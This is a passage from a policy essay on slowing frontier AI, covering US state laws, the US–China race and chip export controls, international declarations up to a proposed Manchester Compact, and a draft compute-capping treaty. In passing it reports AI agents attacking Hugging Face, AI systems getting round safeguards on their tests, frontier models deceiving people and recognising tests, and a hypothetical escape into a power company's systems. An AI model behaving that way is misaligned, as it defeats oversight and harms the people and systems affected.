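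The three state laws on frontier models are still fairly consistent, because they share most of their wording. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor has met most of the strictest requirements. Broader state laws on chatbots or hiring may well conflict more, but that is a weak reason to remove the frontier laws too.

Supporters of state laws argue that states can try different methods and copy what works. The RAISE Act's history gives this argument some support. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Illinois then adopted both, so in a few years legislators can compare Illinois with California and New York, which don't require audits. But if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, there will be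 no unaffected states to compare with, and a mistake in one state will affect the whole country.

A moratorium on state laws with no federal standard would remove the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers. Replacing those rules with a federal law that imposed equal or stronger duties would lose little and would cover the other 47 states. Amodei's proposed federal minimum would let states keep stricter laws, so some differences between states would remain.

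Each of the three states already offers a compromise on reporting by letting its officials accept compliance with a federal incident rule at least as strict as its own. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The June 2026 order would not obviously qualify, since it deals with access to models before release. California and Illinois also accept the case for a single rule within their borders, since both bar their cities from regulating how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk.

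## The argument from China: chip controls, the American lead and the 2026 talks

Like the European and state laws, an American waiting period or compute cap would not bind a laboratory that operates only in China. Opponents of a slowdown build an influential argument on this gap:

1. If the United States slows its frontier AI work, China will carry on at full speed.
2. Chinese developers would take the lead before the delay had made American AI much safer.
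3. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the slowdown would prevent.

Therefore the United States should not slow down alone.

On 13 September, Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but thinks American companies can slow down somewhat without losing their lead. Lifland thinks that lead is too short for such a slowdown to achieve much, and would use an American pause to try to change China's mind about slowing down. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, doubts that China's opposition is permanent. The blogger Stefan Bauschard mainly questions how much harm a Chinese lead would do.

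The argument applies only to one country slowing alone, and many people who want slower AI accept it. josefely (2026) wrote *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* for friends who favour a slowdown. It explains why one country can't manage this by itself and how two might.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Anthropic's *2028*, published during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, argues against a Chinese lead. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, it argues, and powerful AI could remove that limit. An army could also start using a new model's abilities within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had built something like Claude Mythos first, the Communist Party could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had a comparable defence.

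Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse. They are much weaker evidence about which country's developers would keep control of a far more capable system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

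In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

Even someone who is sure that a Chinese lead would be terrible has to weigh it against the risk that slowing would remove. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 30 points. Slowing would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were less than 1/15 as bad as the catastrophe. If the slowdown cut the risk by 0.2 points instead, the threshold would be 1/150. People who expect extinction and people who expect expensive accidents will therefore disagree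 about slowing even if they hold the same view of the Chinese government.

### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts can measure the American lead by comparing when American and Chinese models first reached the same score on a test. If an American model first scored 60% in January and a Chinese model matched it in August, China was seven months behind on that test.

Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In May, Anthropic said it was "at least several months" and called such estimates "necessarily uncertain". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at "several months or more". Castillo and Chan write that, by some measures, Chinese models are just as capable as American ones. Amodei and Anthropic are not independent sources, and both want tighter chip controls, but the Brookings estimate is similar to theirs.

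The choice of test explains part of the range, because a developer can train a model to do well on a popular test without making it equally good at other work. Release dates are also misleading. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the real lead is three months longer than the gap between the release dates.

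The gap in ability can also widen while the lead stays at nine months, if models improve faster. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, discussing Anthropic's research, says the length of task that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model from nine months later can handle tasks almost five times as long. If the doubling time were eight months, the tasks would be only about twice as long.

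### Spending a nine-month lead

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its pace, while China continues at the old American pace. The American lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 18 months. By then, American developers have made nine months' progress at the old pace, so slowing down has delayed them by nine months.

However the United States slows down, its total delay before China catches up is nine months. If it stops completely, China catches up in nine months. If it slows by a quarter, China needs three years, but the total American delay is still nine months. A country that slows alone can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but the total delay can't exceed that lead unless the country falls behind. If the United States wants to stay three months ahead, it can delay by only six. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is at or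 beyond the top of his own estimate of the lead, so he needs either a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

The result changes if Chinese developers depend on copying American ones. Suppose half of China's progress comes from its own work and half from imitation, and the imitated half slows when the Americans do. If the United States halves its pace, China's pace falls to 75% of what it was, and the gap shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month. In the table, the United States always starts nine months ahead and works at half pace.

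| What determines China's progress | China's pace | China catches up after | American delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own work | 100% | 18 months | 9 months |
| Its own work, with a chip shortage that slows it by a fifth | 80% | 30 months | 15 months |
| Half its own work, half copying | 75% | 36 months | 18 months |
| Copying alone | 50% | Never | No limit |

The rows on copying are too favourable to the leader. Chinese developers would still have nine months of existing American work to learn from, so they could continue at full speed and slow down only as they ran out of things to copy. They could then get close to the leader, though their dependence on copying would stop them from overtaking it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close.

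How much Chinese developers copy from American models is in dispute. Anthropic accuses them of "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts, collects an American model's answers and trains its own model on them. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

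If Anthropic is right about the scale of copying, an American slowdown would slow China too, which weakens the claim that China would carry on at full speed. Blocking the copying would help the United States more. In the half-copying example, it would cut China to half its normal pace, so the United States could work at half pace without ever losing its lead.

### How chip controls lengthen the lead

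The United States restricts chip exports to slow China's AI development. It can do this because the best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which relies on equipment from America and its allies. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, TSMC has been banned from selling advanced chips to China since 2022.

A laboratory with fewer chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to improve its algorithms. The shortage matters more as AI does more of the research, because that AI needs chips too. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making its own replacements. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and the tools to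 make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

Chinese developers have found ways round the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

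The Commerce Department then introduced its own rule, which since 19 November 2026 has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule applies to the data centre's owner, who needs the chips, even when the Chinese customer never takes possession of them. Congress was considering even stricter controls in early December.

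Some of the best evidence that the controls work comes from Chinese executives. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the most severe problem. In November 2026, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

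If Moonshot's progress halved, an American company could halve its own pace without losing ground to it. But the estimate comes from unnamed sources at one company and assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the new rule requires licences. Moonshot could also improve its models between major releases.

After four years of chip controls, Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Anthropic blames smuggling, remote access and distillation, and thinks that closing these routes could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Another explanation is that compute matters less than Anthropic believes and Chinese researchers are good at working with little of it. Brookings attributes China's compute shortage to limited capital as well as the controls. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because nobody can observe how long the lead would be without them.

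Chinese commentators expect further controls to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, Asia Times reported before the September summit. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big investments in chips years before the controls and still can't match allied production. That is a good answer for the next few years, the period Anthropic cares about most, but it is less reassuring for a slowdown that has to last a decade.

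### Whether controls make an agreement harder

Amodei proposes in his November essay that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic argues that these aims support each other because China has more reason to negotiate when it is far behind.

But to Beijing, the plan looks like a request to slow down while still short of chips. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute China's hostile response to the September essay partly to its fierce opposition to American containment of its economy. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, responded to Anthropic with a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, the post described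 American proposals for control as an attempt to impose "an order partly defined by American companies".

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will reject any agreement that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual one. This works only if Washington is willing to ease the pressure if China agrees. A restriction that it will never lift may preserve the American lead, but it gives China no reason to bargain.

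So the claim that controls prevent agreement is too strong, but the purpose of the controls matters. If the United States wants a permanent lead, its controls conflict with its diplomacy. If it wants both countries to slow down, it could offer to relax the controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying. That would be risky because the United States can't take back chips it has already sold. Offering China rented access to chips located outside the country would be safer, since the owner could cut it off.

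### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not restrict AI elsewhere in either country's armed forces or in commercial laboratories.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain, but the Fudan centre called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University, 2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under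 the Trump administration.

Xi visited Washington in late September, and the White House announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

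An incident channel would be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems. American officials could say the break-in was an accident and share what they knew, and China would have less reason to treat it as an attack. The channel would not slow the company down, though regular use might build some of the trust that a larger agreement needs.

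Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access took effect. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that he listed this among the trip's major achievements. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

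| Date | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Written: White House account of the meeting |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Written: White House fact sheet |
| November 2026 | Keeping AI under human control | Written: Chinese account of Xi's remarks to Trump |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Spoken: Trump |
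| November 2026 | Humans in all military decisions that use AI | Spoken: Bessent |

The written items are firmer evidence of what the leaders discussed, but none of them is a treaty or limits how fast either country develops AI. The spoken agreement on military decisions would go well beyond the 2024 understanding if it held. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that one switched the system on.

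The White House and Beijing may also give different accounts of what Xi accepts. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, after the September summit, the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's state news agency still used "artificial intelligence" in its November report. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve their disagreements over chips in Shenzhen.

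### What Chinese officials have said about slowing

On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded to the American calls for a slowdown. He said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Singer reads this as a rejection of slowing down.

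However, Guo did not say in his reported remarks whether AI should develop more slowly. He was answering a question about an essay that also called for continued restrictions on chip sales to China, so he may have been objecting to those. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reported that his colleague Mao Ning had taken a similar position in June, calling AI a new challenge that humanity needs to face together.

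Other Chinese officials have been more open about the dangers. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should increase their contacts, guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This commitment is broader than the one on nuclear weapons but vaguer, and a government could repeat it while developing AI as fast as possible.

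Chinese companies' public complaints have mostly been about chips. In that interview, Liang asked for more compute and said nothing about wanting the industry to slow down. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles now worry about safety, but finds that this concern has not yet led to practices as strict as those in American laboratories.

China also has its own reasons to want a joint slowdown. Its officials fear that others could use Mythos against the country, according to Bloomberg reporting that Deccan Chronicle cites. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a lack of compute will leave them further behind. If these fears are justified, slowing both countries would hold back the models China fears most, and might hurt China less than losing a race at full speed. Singer expects Beijing's position to change if Chinese companies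 see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Beijing may instead expect to catch up once its factories make better chips. If so, it would have less reason to accept limits now. Chinese officials can also make the same argument about the United States that Americans make about China. Trump opposes robust regulation and talks about winning, so they could reasonably conclude that the United States would not slow down if China did.

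The evidence suggests that China is unlikely to accept an agreement that keeps it behind, as Amodei's public proposal comes close to doing, but it doesn't show that China would reject every agreement. A better test of China's willingness would be an offer to slow both countries under the same inspections, with some relief from chip controls in return. Beijing's refusal of that offer would give opponents of slowing much stronger evidence than a spokesman's answer at a press briefing.

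## International declarations, from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

The United States and China negotiate over AI mostly with each other, but both have also signed declarations with much larger groups of countries. Since 2023, governments have produced such declarations at four AI summits, at the G20 and around the United Nations. None is a treaty, so a state that ignores one breaks no law. Supporters hope the declarations will lead to a stronger agreement.

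### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks together but set no rules. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test frontier models. The governments at the summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its lead.

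Companies made the most demanding promises of the summit series at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit and set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce them. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

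Most leading American developers had published safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025 or soon after, but the French hosts had shifted their focus to investment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised", with sessions on companies' safety frameworks held in hotels around the city. China was among the 58 countries that signed the final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). In *Paris AI Summit summary*, the computer scientist Ali Knott points out that the statement had nothing concrete on safety and left out the report commissioned at Bletchley.

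Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit agreement, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain found the text too vague on global governance and national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

At India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States returned to endorsing the declaration, along with China and 84 other countries. The declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. It included voluntary initiatives and set no limits on developers. Some frontier companies separately promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages.

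### The Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal, led by Finland and Norway, cited AI systems getting round the safeguards on their tests. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and shared reporting of incidents. They also raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee the models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

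Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Finland and Norway also signed this agreement, along with companies, but testing was no longer mandatory. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". No one is assigned to decide what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides unless a national law settles the matter. A company that already admits outside evaluators doesn't have to change anything, and one that doesn't admit them could argue that keeping them out is consistent with its existing practices.

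Other promises are firmer. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and will install mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise thus covers the period before release, which many rules miss. However, it does not require a company to shut a model down in any particular circumstances. It also applies only to operations within the company's control, which excludes copies of a model whose weights the company has published. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories together agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

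The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. The Call is weaker on two points than the earlier Seoul commitments, which gave companies a deadline for their frameworks and required each company to name a level of risk at which it would stop.

Even the list of signatories varies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that the text was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch list also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The French and Dutch governments' versions also differ slightly from Canada's in wording, as they include "verification" among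 the areas that urgently need results. This may only reflect successive drafts, but a serious limit on AI would depend most on verification.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Neither list includes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments did not join, although Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part in the discussions.

### The Manchester Compact

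Burnham wants an agreement that includes both. In September, before his first meeting with Trump as prime minister, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November, with the AI Security Institute's warning as his evidence, he proposed a Manchester Compact built on four "guardrails". As the Prime Minister's Office sets them out:

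1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

By the institute's account, no developer can yet guarantee the first of these, that AI does what people want. If the Compact required developers to show that their AI does this, no frontier model could pass today, and the rule would amount to a halt. Most developers could say they already comply if the Compact only required them to try. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and those should show which requirement Britain intends.

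The other three guardrails are closer to existing practice. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents and reduce systemic risks, and Illinois will require independent audits. A G20 agreement on the same points would extend these requirements to countries without such laws. None of the four guardrails limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 and hopes to conclude the Compact at a leaders' summit in Manchester that November. That is a long time for the AI industry, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has conceded that governments may have to introduce safeguards before the summit, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suspects that the timetable could shift dramatically,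 based on Burnham's first four months in office.

### Agreement before a British law

Burnham also told MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive legislation. The government replied ten days before Burnham's announcement, stressing the role of existing regulators. Ministers have set no date for a bill.

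There is a reasonable argument for this order. Most frontier developers are American, so Google DeepMind, based in London, is one of the few that a British law would reach at home. If Britain legislated now and the G20 then agreed on different rules, companies would have to comply with both. Waiting also avoids a quarrel with Trump, whose support Britain is seeking and who has threatened the EU over its technology fines.

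But the EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws without waiting for a global agreement, and companies have adapted. Britain could put independent checks and incident reporting into law without any other country's consent, and would then have a year's experience to show the other governments in Manchester. In September Burnham said that governments should make the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). British ministers have few powers to make those decisions until Parliament passes a law. If Parliament waits for the G20 talks and they fail, Britain will still have no law of its own.

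### What the G20 has already agreed

The G20's most recent text on the subject is a poor starting point for Burnham. The group's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and reached consensus, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Britain and China both took part in the joint statement, in which ministers asked members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Ministers added that consumers would determine, through free competition, which AI models best met their needs. The statement does not mention frontier models or human control.

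A companion document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), advises governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they regulate, and describes international cooperation as voluntary. The Japanese news agency Jiji Press, in Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), read the result as a call to avoid rules that would hinder companies' innovation.

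None of this rules out the Compact. The ministers allowed for "engagement in international discussions", and they met soon after the attack on Hugging Face had changed the debate. Still, Burnham is asking the same twenty members to change their positions substantially in fourteen months. The G20 also works by consensus, so one large member can block a text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a diplomatic minefield in which Britain has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from the technology companies.

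### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

The UN has created two bodies of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence without prescribing policy, while the dialogue is a forum open to every member state. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes Bengio, now the panel's co-chair, saying that tests have shown frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested.

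Before the dialogue began, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended that the dialogue aim for a "roadmap" that included a common framework for testing frontier models, written with the scientific panel. Such a framework would help countries that can't afford an institute like Britain's, but it would not give the UN access to any company's models, which only the company or its government can grant.

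On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls in the same month as the Manchester summit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

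China prefers the UN to smaller groups led by Western countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. It would mainly coordinate countries' rules and technical standards and help poorer countries get access to AI. At Chapel Hill a Chinese vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, repeated Xi's call for an early global framework with broad consensus and said the UN should be the main channel for setting standards, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He also praised open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

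Many developing countries have good reason to like this offer, since the summits have given them little say over a technology they mostly import. But an organisation designed to spread AI wouldn't naturally slow its development, and support for open models conflicts with any rule that depends on keeping weights secret. The United States is also unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai while it restricts chip sales to China.

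### Comparing the texts

| Text | Binding force | Verification | Limit on pace | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | None | None | Both |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | None | Companies publish their own frameworks | A company stops if it can't keep risk below its own threshold | Companies from both |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | None | None | None | China only |
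| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | None | None | Both |
| G20 ministerial statement, 2026 | None | None | None | Both |
| Paris Call, 2026 | None | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None | Neither government |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | Undecided | Independent experts | None in the four guardrails | Both, if it succeeds |

The American and Chinese governments have signed the same text only when it required almost nothing of developers. That doesn't prove that one of them would reject any stronger text, because the table contains few cases and the United States declined to sign a statement in 2025 that required very little. American decisions have depended on who was president and what the text seemed to stand for, as well as on what it required. The Seoul commitments also show that American and Chinese companies can accept the same demanding promise, at least when each company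 can interpret it for itself.

### What the earlier declarations led to

Supporters see declarations as groundwork for a later treaty. Inspectors can't check a limit on dangerous capabilities until somebody has worked out how to measure those capabilities, and governments are unlikely to accept the results unless their own experts helped design the tests. A public statement can also build a little of the trust that an assurance game requires.

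The testing institutes are the best evidence for this view. Britain announced its institute at Bletchley, and three years later a letter from that institute gave Burnham the grounds for his campaign. The American institute tested DeepSeek's models and found that they readily complied with malicious requests. Both institutes survived a change of government. The summit doesn't deserve all the credit, since Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI set up months earlier. But the deadline of a summit gave other governments a reason to copy the idea, and a network for comparing methods now exists.

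Developers promised safety frameworks in Seoul, published them and got used to maintaining them, and California then made them compulsory. Because the largest companies already had frameworks, legislators could present the law as a modest step, and companies found it harder to argue that it was impractical.

The part of the Seoul commitments that would have restrained companies, the promise not to develop a model whose risks they can't contain, fared worse. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. It faced criticism but no penalty. The institutes' purpose has shifted too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network dropped "safety" from its name. The institutes still test models, but no government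 has given them the power to stop one.

Critics think declarations can do harm by making it look as though governments have acted. After the 2025 summit, an opinion column in *Deccan Herald* compared voluntary pledges to the early history of car safety, when thousands of people died before seat belts became mandatory. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people supported, asked governments for enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments haven't agreed on any.

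A declaration can replace limits on AI only if governments would otherwise have imposed them. The summits did not displace the EU's AI Act, which passed while they were going on. They had little to displace in the United States, where Trump opposes robust regulation whatever other countries declare. The criticism that declarations replace limits fits Britain best. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, and the prime minister now cites an international agreement as the reason to wait.

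Environmental diplomacy offers a precedent for each side. In 1985 countries signed an ozone convention that set no limits, and in 1987 they added the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The 1992 climate convention also began without binding cuts, and carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals, but AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. Frontier AI therefore looks more like the climate case, except that only a few companies would have to change what they do.

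Burnham may have to choose between a text that all G20 members will sign and a stricter one for what Politico calls a "coalition of the willing". The smaller group would contain few frontier developers, but it would still have some power because the Netherlands and Japan, both on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories, make equipment that advanced chip factories need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Countries willing to use that position could influence the pace of AI everywhere, though doing so without American support would be far more hostile than anything they have signed so far.

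## A draft treaty to halt work towards superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would halt work towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. The declarations that the United States and China have both signed place almost no demands on AI developers. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on the precedents for each, so that governments would have a text ready if they ever wanted one quickly. Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign it soon.

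### What the treaty would forbid

Each party would promise not to build superintelligence, and not to permit work that makes material progress towards it. The second promise matters more in practice, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build such a system, so a company couldn't excuse a banned training run by saying it had a more modest aim.

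Like the European and American laws, the draft uses training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
| More than 10^22, up to these limits | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Up to 10^22 | No restriction |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American states' threshold for frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is above the cap, so nobody could train an equivalent model from scratch. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap.

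For a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could stop a medium-sized training run anywhere in the treaty's territory. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Officials could make exceptions for uses they considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

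A second set of rules covers chips, measuring computing power against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place or network would have to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could break the cap only very slowly.

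Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, listing their locations and serial numbers, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely. Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training to be spread across scattered sites, or improves AI chips. Without these restrictions, better methods would gradually undo the limits on compute. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

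### Who would run it, and what happens to outsiders

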